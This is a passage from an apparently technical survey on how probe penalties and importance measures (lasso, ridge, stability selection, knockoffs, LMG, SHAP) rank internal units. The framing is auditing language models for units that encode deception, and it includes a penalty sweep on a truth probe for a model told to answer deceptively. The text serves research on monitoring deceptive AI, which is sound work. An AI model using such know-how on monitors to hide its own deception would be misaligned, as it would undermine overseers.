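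The strength of the ridge penalty, λ, determines what a ranking by weight measures. When λ is small, the ranking reflects what each unit adds to all the others. As λ grows, each weight on standardised units approaches r / λ, where r is the unit's correlation with the label, so the ranking approaches the order of those correlations. A researcher who tunes λ for accuracy gets a ranking somewhere between the two, usually without having decided what it should measure.

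Ridge has a different problem with groups of copies. Suppose ten identical units each correlate 0.5 with the label, and an eleventh, uncorrelated with them, correlates 0.2. Because the copies are identical, ridge gives them equal weights, and each satisfies

10w + λw = 0.5

With λ = 1, each copy gets a weight of 0.5 / 11, or about 0.045. The lone unit gets 0.2 / 2 = 0.10, more than twice as much. The copies' combined weight is 0.45, so the probe relies on them far more than on the lone unit, but a list of the largest weights would start with the lone unit. At this penalty, five copies are enough to make each copy's weight smaller than the lone unit's. The order also depends on the penalty, since all eleven weights are equal at λ = 5 and the copies rank higher at any larger value.

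This dilution is worst for the concepts that a model represents most redundantly. If deception were spread over hundreds of similar units, each might get too little weight to make the list.

Lasso concentrates the weight instead. For two identical units, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, and so does the L1 penalty as long as both weights have the same sign. A total weight of 0.4 can therefore be split into 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or any other such pair without changing the predictions or the penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove this in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, along with the result that any strictly convex penalty, such as ridge, gives identical units identical weights. The split a researcher gets from lasso depends on the software.

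When units are similar but not identical, lasso usually has one solution, but small differences between the units determine it. In the earlier example, where units 1 and 2 have label correlations of 0.51 and 0.49, lasso keeps unit 1 and sets unit 2 to zero for any penalty between 0.31 and 0.51. If the correlations were 0.49 and 0.51 in another sample, it would keep only unit 2. Two research teams could therefore publish lists with no unit in common, even though their probes were equally accurate.

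Zou and Hastie also point out that lasso selects at most as many predictors as there are examples. A lasso probe trained on 600 prompts can select at most 600 units, however many carry the concept.

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron using an L1 penalty, which tends to give one unit a large weight whether or not the network contains near-copies of it. The neuron's large weight is therefore weak evidence that the network stores sentiment in one place.

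Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to keep the sparsity of lasso and still treat similar predictors alike. For two standardised predictors whose weights have the same sign, they prove that

|wᵢ − wⱼ| / Σ|y| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where λ₂ is the strength of the L2 term and Σ|y| is the sum of the absolute label values. The bound falls to zero as ρ approaches 1, so strongly correlated units tend to enter or leave the list together. They also multiply all the weights by 1 + λ₂ to undo some of the shrinkage, which leaves the order of the units unchanged.

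The elastic net avoids an arbitrary choice between copies, but it still dilutes their weight. Adding an L1 penalty of 0.1 to the ridge example gives each of the ten copies a weight of 0.4 / 11 = 0.036 and the lone unit a weight of 0.1 / 2 = 0.05. All eleven units have nonzero weights, and the lone unit still ranks first.

### When lasso finds the right set

Statisticians have worked out when lasso can be trusted to select the right predictors. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, assume that a few relevant predictors generate the outcome through a linear equation and that all others have a true weight of zero. They show that, as the data grow, lasso recovers the relevant set if, and almost only if, every irrelevant predictor satisfies what they call the irrepresentable condition:

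|c · C₁₁⁻¹ · sign(β)| < 1

Here c is the vector of the irrelevant predictor's correlations with the relevant ones, C₁₁ is the matrix of correlations among the relevant predictors, and sign(β) contains the signs of their true weights. To test the condition, one would regress the irrelevant predictor on the relevant ones, multiply each coefficient by the sign of that predictor's true weight, and check whether the absolute value of the sum is below 1.

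Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) give a simple example that violates the condition in *Stability Selection*. They simulated 200 examples with 200 predictors each and an outcome equal to x₁ + x₂ plus noise. A third predictor had no effect of its own but had correlation ρ with each of the first two, which were uncorrelated with each other. The sum in the condition is then 2ρ, so the condition fails once ρ exceeds 0.5, and lasso always includes the third predictor. At ρ = 0.6, the third predictor correlates more strongly with the outcome than either relevant predictor does, because it contains some of both. Zhao and Yu show that when the condition fails, no amount of data and no penalty strength makes lasso reliable.

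The condition can hold even when predictors are highly correlated. If every pair of predictors has a correlation of 0.9 and two of them are relevant, both with positive weights, the sum is 1.8 / 1.9, or about 0.95. Because this is below 1, lasso recovers the right set with enough data, but it may need a great deal because the value is so close to 1.

A probe researcher cannot check the condition without already knowing the relevant units. The theorem also assumes that a correct sparse set exists, but people label an answer deceptive because of what it says, and no equation in a few activations generates that label. One can still define the relevant units as those with nonzero weights in a least-squares fit to unlimited data. But this set isn't unique when some units are exact copies of others. It also includes suppressors and leaves out units like the third predictor above, which an auditor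 looking for units that encode deception would want on the list.

### Stability selection and knockoffs

If lists change from sample to sample, one remedy is to fit many samples and keep what recurs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose the following procedure, which they call stability selection:

1. Draw a random half of the examples.
2. Run lasso on it and record which predictors have nonzero weights.
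3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the predictors that lasso selected in more than a set share of the runs, typically between 60% and 90%.

They also prove a bound on the expected number of false selections:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where p is the number of predictors, q is the average number that lasso selects per run, and π is the required share. For a probe on 2,500 units with a threshold of 90%, lasso could select about 45 units per run and the list would contain at most one false unit on average.

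They tried the method on data from 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes each. They shuffled all but six genes across the samples, which removed any real relation between the shuffled genes and the outcome. Ordinary lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, still included 14 of the shuffled genes. Cross-validation picks the penalty that predicts best, and that penalty evidently does not reliably separate real predictors from irrelevant ones. With stability selection, four of the six real genes stood out clearly. All six did when they also varied the penalty on each gene at random, a variant they call the randomised lasso. In the three-predictor example, this variant selects the two relevant predictors almost every time and the irrelevant one much less often.

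Stability selection takes only about three times as much computation as tenfold cross-validation when predictors outnumber examples. Its weak point is that the bound assumes all irrelevant predictors are equally likely to be selected by mistake. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that this may not hold for real data, although the bound held up well in their tests on two real sets of predictors. In a language model, an irrelevant unit that is strongly correlated with several relevant ones is much more likely to be selected than one correlated with none.

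*Variable selection with error control* (2011) drops the assumption. It uses both halves of every random split and bounds the number of selected predictors that the underlying method rarely selects. The paper argues that precisely defining signal and noise predictors does not help in understanding the procedure. The resulting guarantee is sounder but narrower, since it covers how repeatable a selection is but not why a unit recurs, and the suppressors in the brain simulation also recurred.

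Copies also cause trouble when units are ranked by how often lasso selects them across repeated runs, a problem *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) calls vote splitting. When several predictors are close proxies for the same signal, lasso tends to choose only one of them in each run. Two equally good proxies are then each selected in about half of the runs, so both miss a 60% threshold, while a weaker predictor without a proxy may be selected nearly every time. The paper proves that the resulting ranking tends to put the proxies below the weaker predictor, even where they would predict new data better. The list doesn't fill up with interchangeable units, but an auditor using it could miss the concept's main carriers altogether.

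Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that one can record how often lasso selects at least one member of a group. This avoids splitting the count between correlated units. If two proxies each appear in half of the runs, but never together, their group has a selection frequency near 100%. However, the researcher has to define the groups beforehand, and the result supports a claim only about the group as a whole, not about any unit in it.

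Knockoffs, a method developed by the statisticians Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès, control false selections by adding fake predictors. For each unit, the researcher generates an artificial one, its knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other units but no connection to the label beyond what the real units explain. The researcher then fits one probe to the real units and the knockoffs together and computes, for each unit,

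Wⱼ = |weight of unit j| − |weight of its knockoff|

A unit that adds no information beyond the others is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The researcher sets the threshold so that the expected share of false units on the list stays below a chosen level, such as 10%.

Correlated units weaken the method because a knockoff must have the same correlations with the other units as its original. If two units correlate at 0.9 and their knockoffs are built to correlate equally with their originals, that correlation must be at least 0.8. For units that correlate at 0.99, it must be at least 0.98. If the units are exact copies, each knockoff equals its original and neither unit can be selected. The list of selected units still contains few false ones, but it may be empty. Generating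 valid knockoffs also requires a good model of how the activations vary together, which is hard to estimate for thousands of units from a few hundred prompts.

Knockoffs test whether a unit adds information about the label once all other units are known. A suppressor does, so selecting it counts as correct. A unit with an exact copy does not, so selecting it counts as a false discovery, even if it is the best single predictor in the model. An auditor who wants to know which units encode deception would therefore want some of these classifications reversed.

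### A penalty sweep on a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report how much the choice of penalty affects a probe's feature ranking in a language model. The model, Google's open Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, had to judge factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. One probe they considered was a logistic regression on the residual stream, which earlier researchers had trained without a penalty. The paper ranks learned features by how closely their directions align with the probe's weight vector. The researchers refitted the probe with three penalty strengths and compared the 30 top-ranked features of each fit with those of the unpenalised one.

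| Penalty | Jaccard overlap with the unpenalised top 30 | Features shared, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (C = 1) | 0.62 | 23 |
| Medium (C = 0.1) | 0.43 | 18 |
| Strong (C = 0.01) | 0.07 | 4 |

C is the inverse of the penalty strength. The counts follow from the Jaccard values. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one fit over another, even though 26 of the 30 features differ between the two extremes of C. Four shared features are still far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 30 from the autoencoder's 16,384 features would almost never share one.

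Collinearity is a likely cause, because a stronger penalty shifts the ranking from what each input adds to the others towards how well it predicts on its own. Differences in scale between the inputs could also contribute, as could perfect separation of the training statements, which would leave the unpenalised reference fit with no finite best weights. The reported accuracies are for the training data, and accuracy on new statements might have distinguished the fits better. These caveats don't make the ranking reliable, because it changes with a setting that researchers often leave at its default.

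Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features this probe relies on are not well defined unless one fixes the penalty arbitrarily. In their main analysis, they replaced the probe with a truth direction from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues, which has no penalty to set. One computes it by regressing the activations on two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it contains a negation, and keeping the part associated with truth. The probe predicts the label from the activations, whereas the truth direction describes how the activations change with the label, so in the terms of Haufe and colleagues it is a pattern rather than a filter. The truth direction gives the same ranking every time on the same data, although ablating its top-ranked features changed few of the model's answers.

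## Other measures of a predictor's importance and where they disagree

Psychologists, ecologists and market researchers have ranked correlated predictors for decades, and statisticians have offered them many alternatives to the coefficient. Grömping (2015) reviews these measures in *Variable importance in regression models* and finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of them. The measures all agree when the predictors are uncorrelated, but Grömping expects that statisticians will never settle on one way to divide importance among correlated predictors.

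### Three units under seven measures

In a simple example, a probe has three units, A, B and C. A and B are near-duplicates that each correlate 0.5 with the label and 0.9 with each other. C correlates 0.4 with the label and 0 with A and B. The units and the label have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the probe is a least-squares fit, so every measure has an exact formula. R², the share of the label's variance that a fit explains, is 0.42 for all three units. A and B together contribute 0.26 of this, and C contributes 0.16.

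*Correlation with the label*, r, measures how well a unit predicts the label on its own. Its square is the R² of a probe that uses only that unit, which is 0.25 for A and B and 0.16 for C. Structure coefficients rank the units in the same order, because in a least-squares fit each one equals r divided by the square root of the full probe's R², as Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012) note in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*.

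The *standardised coefficient*, w, which holds the other units fixed, is 0.40 for C and 0.26 for both A and B, so C now ranks first.

*Unique R²*, or the squared semipartial correlation, is the explained variance that the probe loses if a researcher removes one unit and refits:

R²(all units) − R²(all except j) = wⱼ² (1 − Rⱼ²)

Here Rⱼ² is the share of unit j's variance that the other units explain. C has a unique R² of 0.16. A's is 0.07 × 0.19, or 0.013, because B can replace it almost completely. Unique R² ranks units in the same order as their t-statistics.

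None of these measures adds up to the R² of 0.42. The squared correlations sum to 0.66 because they count the overlap between A and B twice, and the unique shares sum to 0.19 because they leave it out. The remaining measures add up to R².

*Pratt's product* is wⱼrⱼ. Hoffman proposed it in 1960, and Pratt later derived it from a set of axioms. It is 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.13 for A and B, and 0.16 for C.

*LMG* takes its name from Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who published it in 1980. A researcher adds the units to the probe one at a time, notes how much R² rises when unit j enters, and averages this gain over all possible orders:

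LMG(j) = (1 / p!) Σ [R²(units before j, plus j) − R²(units before j)]

where p is the number of units and the sum runs over all p! orders. A raises R² by 0.25 if it enters before B and by 0.013 if it enters after B. Each happens in half of the orders, so A's share is 0.13. C adds 0.16 wherever it enters. Several researchers have reinvented this measure. Game theorists know it as the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players, and in dominance analysis, which the psychologist David Budescu introduced in 1993, it is the general dominance index.

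*Relative weights*, in the version J.W. Johnson published in 2000, approximate LMG without fitting so many models:

1. Replace the units with the same number of uncorrelated variables z₁, z₂ and so on, each as close as possible to its own unit.
2. Regress the label on these variables. Because they are uncorrelated, each one explains a separate amount of variance, cⱼ².
3. Divide each cⱼ² among the original units in proportion to their squared correlations λᵢⱼ² with zⱼ, so that RW(i) = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ² cⱼ².

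In the example, A's counterpart correlates 0.85 with A and 0.53 with B. A therefore receives 72% of the variance that its own counterpart explains and 28% of the variance that B's counterpart explains, for a total that is again 0.13.

*PMVD*, short for proportional marginal variance decomposition, is Barry Feldman's variant of LMG. It averages the same gains but weights each order in proportion to

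1 / Π [R²(all units) − R²(first i units)]

with the product running from i = 1 to p − 1. An order counts for more if its early units already explain most of what the full probe explains. For two standardised units, the formula that Grömping gives in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) simplifies to

PMVD(1) = R² × w₁² / (w₁² + w₂²)

so PMVD ranks two units exactly as their coefficients do. A and B have equal coefficients and get 0.13 each.

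| Measure | A and B, each | C | Sum over the three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Squared coefficient | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Unique R² | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Pratt, LMG, relative weights, PMVD | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Correlation is the only measure that ranks A and B ahead of C. LMG was meant to handle correlated predictors, but it still ranks C first because it splits the pair's 0.26 between A and B. Each unit's share shrinks further with more copies. Cho and Joseph (2026) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that each of p perfectly correlated variables gets a Shapley share of 1/p, which approaches zero as p grows. A list of the top LMG units, like a ridge probe's list, can therefore miss a concept that many units carry.

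### Suppressors and proxies

In the three-unit example, the measures that divide R² all agree because A and B are interchangeable. They disagree on two other pairs of units. The first is the suppressor pair from the previous section, in which unit 1 correlates 0.5 with the label, unit 2 correlates 0 with it, and the units correlate 0.6 with each other. In the second pair, unit 1 again correlates 0.5 with the label, and unit 2 is a proxy for unit 1 that correlates 0.9 with it and 0.45 with the label. Because 0.45 = 0.9 × 0.5, the proxy adds nothing once unit 1 is in the probe, and its coefficient is zero.

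| Measure | Unit 1 | Suppressor | Unit 1 | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Coefficient | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unique R² | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pratt | 0.39 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| LMG, relative weights | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| PMVD | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |

An auditor who wants units that encode deception would keep the proxy and drop the suppressor, and correlation is the only one of these measures that does so. PMVD does the opposite, assigning no importance to the proxy and more to the suppressor than LMG does.

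Pratt's product is zero for both units. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, it is a unit's entry in the filter times its entry in the pattern, up to a constant, so it is zero when either entry is zero. It can also be negative. In the earlier example of two units that correlate 0.9 with each other and 0.53 and 0.47 with the label, the weaker unit has a Pratt share of about −0.02 but an LMG share of 0.11.

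Grömping and many others reject Pratt's product because a negative share of explained variance makes no sense. *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, 2018) replies that Pratt's product is the only measure in Grömping's review with both a theoretically based definition of importance and a simple method of estimation. According to Grömping, the measure's current advocates agree that negative products are a warning, and that nobody should draw conclusions about importance before finding their cause. Negative products would probably be common in a probe with thousands of correlated units.

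Comparing several measures can expose a suppressor that a single one would hide. Nathans and colleagues used three test scores from 301 school pupils to predict a fourth, deductive reasoning. The addition test had a coefficient of −0.16, which was statistically significant, but correlated only 0.04 with reasoning. They then averaged each test's gain in R² separately for probes of different sizes:

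| Other tests already in the model | Numeric | Arithmetic | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.108 | 0.002 |
| One | 0.122 | 0.070 | 0.009 |
| Two | 0.092 | 0.038 | 0.022 |

The gains for numeric and arithmetic shrink as other tests are added to the model, because the tests overlap. The gain for addition grows, which is typical of a suppressor. LMG averages over these rows and gives addition 0.011, but a weak, ordinary predictor could have the same value.

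### Should a unit with a zero coefficient get zero importance?

Feldman designed PMVD around a requirement called exclusion: a predictor whose coefficient is zero in the full model must get no importance. He considered such predictors spurious. Cho and Joseph likewise call it a serious issue that Shapley measures credit inactive variables. In their example, the outcome is

y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001 x₃

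where x₃ correlates 0.9 with x₁ and neither correlates with x₂. The Shapley share of x₃ is 0.20, even though x₃ contributes almost nothing to the equation. The corresponding proportional share is 0.0000005. Herin and colleagues had carried the proportional approach over to nonlinear models in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), which found that with correlated inputs the Shapley measure fails to detect inputs that are absent from the model.

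In these examples, the researchers know the equation that produced the outcome, so "inactive" has a clear meaning. Grömping objects that in observational data, a zero coefficient is compatible with opposite causal structures. Suppose x₁ influences x₂ and x₃, and these two influence the outcome. Once x₂ and x₃ are in the regression, x₁ has a coefficient of zero, although the whole effect originates with it. If instead x₂ influences x₁, x₃ and the outcome, and nothing depends on x₁, its coefficient is also zero, but here x₁ has no effect on the outcome. Both structures lead to the same regression equation, so no formula based on that regression can give x₁ the right importance in both.

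The same ambiguity can arise in a probe that takes units from several layers. An early unit might produce a signal that a later unit passes on. If the later unit contains all of the early unit's information about the label, the early unit's coefficient is zero even though the later unit depends on it. But an early unit that affects no later computation could also have a zero coefficient. Only an intervention on the model can distinguish the two cases.

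LMG divides credit between correlated predictors more evenly than PMVD, which makes its shares more stable. Grömping regards the more even division as a sensible precaution when the causal structure is unknown. The two units from the previous section correlate 0.9 with each other and 0.51 and 0.49 with the label. LMG gives them shares of 0.14 and 0.12, whereas PMVD gives them 0.22 and 0.04. If sampling error swapped the two label correlations, the LMG shares would hardly change, but the PMVD shares would be reversed. In Grömping's simulations with four predictors, PMVD estimates also varied distinctly more than LMG estimates when the predictors were positively correlated. They varied less when some true coefficients were zero.

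Wallard (2015) warns in *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors* that this evening out can reverse the order of a correlated predictor and an independent one. For example, if we add a third unit that is uncorrelated with the pair just described and has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, its coefficient is 0.30, nearly twice the weaker pair member's 0.16. But its LMG share is only 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the weaker member. Wallard therefore advises against treating LMG as a full alternative to the regression.

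The disagreement about exclusion is partly about what the ranking is for. Grömping distinguishes judging a predictor by what it adds to the others (the conditional perspective) from judging it by itself (the marginal perspective). The conditional perspective is better for finding a small set of variables that predicts well, and the marginal perspective is better for explanation. For probes, exclusion is therefore reasonable if a company wants a monitor that has few inputs and needs little compute, but unreasonable if an auditor wants to find every unit that encodes deception.

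### The case for dominance analysis

Budescu argued that a good measure should reflect what a predictor contributes alone, on top of some of the others, and on top of all of them. LMG does this by construction. Its shares are never negative and always sum to R². Dominance analysis also compares predictors pair by pair. One predictor completely dominates another if it adds more to every set of the remaining predictors. This is a much stronger finding than a larger average, and it does not depend on how the sets are weighted. In the three-unit example, C does not completely dominate A, which the LMG ranking does not show. Without B in the probe, A adds 0.25 and C adds 0.16, but with B, A adds only 0.013.

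Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002) compared eight methods in simulations and counted how often each identified the dominant predictor. Budescu's and Johnson's methods did better than the commonly used ones. This is evidence in their favour, but the test requires deciding beforehand which predictor is dominant, which is what the measures disagree about.

Shabuz and Garthwaite (2019), in *Contribution of Individual Variables to the Regression Sum of Squares*, question why a predictor's role in smaller models should matter to someone asking about its role in one particular model. In their example, which uses data from a petroleum refinery, removing one of four predictors lowers R² only from 0.905 to 0.902, and that predictor's coefficient is not significant at the 5% level. Yet LMG gives it 0.150, more than twice the 0.064 it gives another predictor that is clearly significant. This ranking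 would mislead someone who wants to simplify the model, but perhaps not someone studying which measurements carry information about the outcome, since the predictor's correlation with the outcome is −0.64.

### Objections to Johnson's method

The dispute over relative weights is about whether a good approximation is enough. Johnson compared his method with LMG on 31 real and simulated datasets and found that it came closer to LMG than an older approximation did in 28 of them. Later studies also found that the two methods agree closely. Advocates took this as a sign that both measure something real, because the calculations are so different.

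Wallard uses trigonometry to show that Johnson's method and LMG give identical results for two predictors, but argues that this does not validate either. Johnson's method starts from a set of uncorrelated variables, which can be chosen in infinitely many ways. For any given predictor, one choice yields its squared correlation with the outcome and another yields its unique R². Johnson chose the variables closest to the original predictors, which gives a result between these extremes. LMG also falls between them, so we should expect some similarity.

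In 2014, Thomas and colleagues argued that the method is theoretically flawed and that researchers should stop using it. They objected to the step that passes importance from the uncorrelated variables back to the original predictors. Johnson justified this step by regressing the original predictors on the uncorrelated variables, even though those variables are themselves built from the predictors. In *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, Chang and Chen (2025) defend the calculation without that justification. They treat the squared correlations as one rule for reallocating importance and judge it by how well the result approximates LMG. In their simulations, Johnson's choice of uncorrelated variables consistently did better than other common choices.

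This answers the objection only for someone who already accepts LMG, and relative weights sometimes approximate LMG poorly. Shabuz and Garthwaite constructed a dataset with six predictors in which the outcome is almost a perfect linear function of the last five. The first predictor has a coefficient of 0.01 but the highest correlation with the outcome, 0.81, because it overlaps with all the others. LMG ranks it first and relative weights rank it last. A language model may well contain units that summarise many others in this way, so an auditor should not assume that the two rankings would agree there.

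### What it takes to apply them to a probe

LMG requires an R² for every non-empty subset of units, which means 2ᵖ − 1 fits for p units. For 12 units that is 4,095 fits, which took Shabuz and Garthwaite 0.28 seconds. The same software could not calculate the measure for 20 units. For the 2,560 residual-stream coordinates of the *Temporal Preference Concepts* probe, the number of subsets has 771 digits.

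A researcher can make the calculation possible by drawing random orders and averaging each unit's gain over them. One order takes about as much computation as one regression, since each step can build on the last. Shabuz and Garthwaite report that 500 random orders give a good approximation. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, developed faster calculations that allow many more. A model with much redundancy would require more than 500. If 100 units are copies of one another, each gets credit only in the orders where it comes before the other 99. In 500 orders, this happens about five times per unit, give or take two, so the copies would get quite different shares by chance.

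Having more units than examples causes a problem that sampling does not solve. With 600 prompts, the first 599 units to enter will generally fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. R² is then 1, and every later unit adds nothing to it. Among 2,560 units, any given unit enters too late in about three quarters of the orders, so its share provides little information about the concept. Bell and colleagues avoid crediting memorisation by attributing R² on new data. However, a useless unit can make predictions on new data worse, so the shares can be negative.

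Relative weights take much less computation, because they need one matrix square root instead of many model fits. When there are more units than examples, Grömping suggests first estimating a regularised correlation matrix, which pulls the estimated correlations between units towards zero. The stronger the regularisation, the closer the relative weights come to squared correlations. The researcher's choice of regularisation strength therefore affects the ranking, much as the ridge penalty does for coefficients.

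Cho and Joseph reduce the computation the proportional approach requires by selecting active variables first and dividing importance only among those. With 12 selected units, their method would evaluate about 4,000 subsets, however many units the probe started with. But their proof that the selection leaves the shares unchanged assumes that there is a unique smallest set of variables that predicts as well as all of them. A model with exact copies has no such set, because either copy could be included.

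Most probes are logistic, so there is no ordinary R² to divide. A common replacement is

pseudo-R² = 1 − (loss of the probe / loss of a probe with only a constant)

where the loss is −Σ log P(correct label). Chevan and Sutherland showed in 1991 that one can average gains over orders for any such measure of fit, a method they called hierarchical partitioning. Chang and Chen also point to a version of relative weights for logistic regression. Perfect separation interferes here as well, because once the units that have entered separate the classes, later units have nothing left to explain.

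### Ranking groups instead of units

If A and B count as one entry, their combined value is 0.26, compared with 0.16 for C, and there is no need to split the credit between them. When a group of predictors is uncorrelated with the rest, every measure that fully divides R² into non-negative shares gives the group's members shares that sum to the group's R². A researcher could therefore also calculate the individual shares and add them up.

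That shortcut fails when the groups are correlated, because a group's share can then differ from the sum of its units' shares. If three identical units each correlate 0.5 with the label, each gets an LMG share of 0.083, so two of them together have 0.167. If the researcher enters those two as one group, the group and the third unit split the total R² of 0.25 evenly, and the group gets 0.125. Researchers should therefore choose the groups from the correlations between activations before looking at the shares.

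Changing the variables that represent a group of correlated units can also change the importance assigned to units outside the group. Shabuz and Garthwaite used economic data in which two of four predictors of employment, a price index and gross national product, correlate 0.99. When they replaced these two with their scaled sum and difference, the predictions and the other two coefficients stayed the same, but the LMG share of unemployment, one of the remaining predictors, rose from 0.10 to 0.16. The equivalent for probes would be to express the same activations in different coordinates. Entering the correlated units as one group removes this dependence, because the R² of a least-squares fit is the same for either set of variables.

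Grouping units also makes the calculation manageable, because twelve groups require only 4,095 fits even if they contain thousands of units. However, as with stability selection on groups, the result applies only to each group as a whole.

### SHAP values for a linear probe

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is probably the best-known importance measure among machine-learning researchers. It applies the Shapley value to a single prediction instead of to R². SHAP takes the difference between the probe's score on one text and its average score, and divides it among the units.

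To do this, one needs the expected score when only some units' activations are known. If the researcher treats the units as independent, each unknown activation can be replaced by its mean x̄ⱼ. For a set S of known units, the expected score is then

v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (units in S) + Σ wⱼx̄ⱼ (all other units)

Adding unit j to the set replaces wⱼx̄ⱼ with wⱼxⱼ and changes nothing else. The gain is the same in every order, so averaging over orders has no effect, and the SHAP value is

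φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

This is the weight times the activation's deviation from its mean. For a logistic probe, the formula holds for the log-odds but not for the probability.

Researchers often rank units by averaging the absolute size of their SHAP values over many texts. For a linear probe, this average is |wⱼ| times the unit's mean absolute deviation. If the activations are normally distributed, it equals 0.8 times the absolute standardised coefficient and gives the same order. Agreement between the two rankings is therefore not independent evidence for either. C again ranks above A and B, and the suppressor scores 60% as high as the unit it corrects.

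Standardised coefficients and mean absolute SHAP values can rank learned features differently when some features rarely fire. In the earlier example, two on/off units have equal effects, but one fires on half of the texts and the other on 1%. The common unit's standardised coefficient is five times that of the rare unit, while its mean absolute SHAP value is 25 times as large. Average SHAP values are therefore a poor way to search for a feature that fires only on rare, dangerous requests.

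One can also calculate SHAP values without assuming independence, by predicting the unknown activations from the known ones. This brings back the dispute about zero coefficients, because a unit with a zero coefficient can then have a nonzero SHAP value. In the proxy example, if the expected activations depend linearly on the known ones, the proxy's SHAP value is 0.225 times its activation, even though the probe multiplies that activation by zero and changing it would not change the score. The proxy gets credit because its activation helps predict that of unit 1, a relationship in the data that plays no part in the probe's calculation.

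### What the formulas leave out

All these measures describe the fit of a probe to a set of activations and labels. Correlation, unique R², Pratt's product, LMG, relative weights and PMVD require only the correlations among the units and the label. SHAP requires the probe's weights and the activations. None of them uses the later layers' parameters or the text the model then writes.

Two language models could produce identical activations at the probed layer even if only one of them uses unit A in later layers. Every measure would give A the same importance in both models.

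Grömping warns that an intervention may change the correlations among predictors as well as the predictor it targets, so shares of R² computed from the original data may no longer apply. If a researcher sets A to zero in the example, A and B no longer correlate at 0.9, and the probe receives a combination of activations that was rare in its training data. Grömping still considers variables with high shares natural candidates for an intervention when no causal model is available. On that view, an importance ranking can help a safety researcher decide which units to ablate first, and the ablation then provides the evidence about whether those units are used.

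## Which internal units can meaningfully be ranked

A ranking of units by importance is useful only if the units mean something. An activation vector has one coordinate for each axis, and the same vector would have different coordinates along other axes. If the choice of axes is arbitrary, any ranking of the coordinates is also arbitrary, whichever importance measure produced it.

### Turning the axes

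Suppose a ridge probe uses two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.3. A researcher then turns both axes by an angle θ and leaves every data point where it is. The new coordinates are

x₁′ = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

x₂′ = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ

and the weights change by the same formulas. The table shows two turns of about 37 degrees in opposite directions, for which cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = ±0.6. The score is for a text with activations of 2 and 1 on the original axes.

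| Axes | First weight | Second weight | Score | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Turned by 37° | 0.50 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Turned by −37° | 0.14 | 0.48 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The score and the sum of squared weights, which sets the ridge penalty, are the same in every row. Every probe on the old axes therefore has a counterpart on the new ones with the same predictions and penalty. Refitting the probe after turning the axes gives the counterpart of the old solution. But the ranking changes each time. On the original axes, the coordinates look about equally important. After the first turn, only the first coordinate matters, and after the opposite turn, the second is by far the most important.

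Haufe and colleagues' correction does not help here, because the activation pattern is also a vector whose entries change with the axes. Rotating the axes does change a lasso probe and its predictions, because the lasso penalty depends on the sum of absolute weights. Someone who uses lasso is in effect assuming that the concept lies along a few of the axes, which is reasonable only if the axes are special in some way. Standardising the new coordinates would also change a ridge fit, since their standard deviations generally differ from those of the old coordinates.

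Rotating the coordinate basis does not change the direction of the ridge probe's weight vector. A residual-stream probe can therefore find a meaningful direction even if none of the coordinates it combines is meaningful on its own.

### Why neurons have natural axes

The axes of the residual stream are close to arbitrary. Each layer multiplies the stream by a parameter matrix before applying any nonlinear function to the result. One could rotate the axes of the whole stream and adjust these matrices to compensate, and the model would produce the same output for every prompt. This works despite the normalisation step before each block, because that step divides the vector by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change, and one can merge its scaling factors for individual coordinates into the next matrix. A researcher could therefore find different lists of "deception coordinates" in two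 models that behave identically.

Training may still favour some axes. The massive activations that Chen and colleagues measured occur in single coordinates, whereas a random rotation would spread them over many. Since these values barely change with the input, they are poor evidence that other coordinates align with concepts.

MLP neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Suppose the function turns negative values into zero, and two neurons receive inputs of 1 and −1. The outputs are 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same inputs have coordinates 0 and −1.41, which become 0 and 0, and they stay 0 and 0 when we rotate the axes back. Rotating the axes inside the MLP therefore changes what the model computes. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, which Arora and colleagues define as one in which the architecture encourages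 features to line up with the axes. Features may still not line up with them, and for several years most interpretability researchers believed that concepts did not line up with neurons.

### Superposition and the move to learned features

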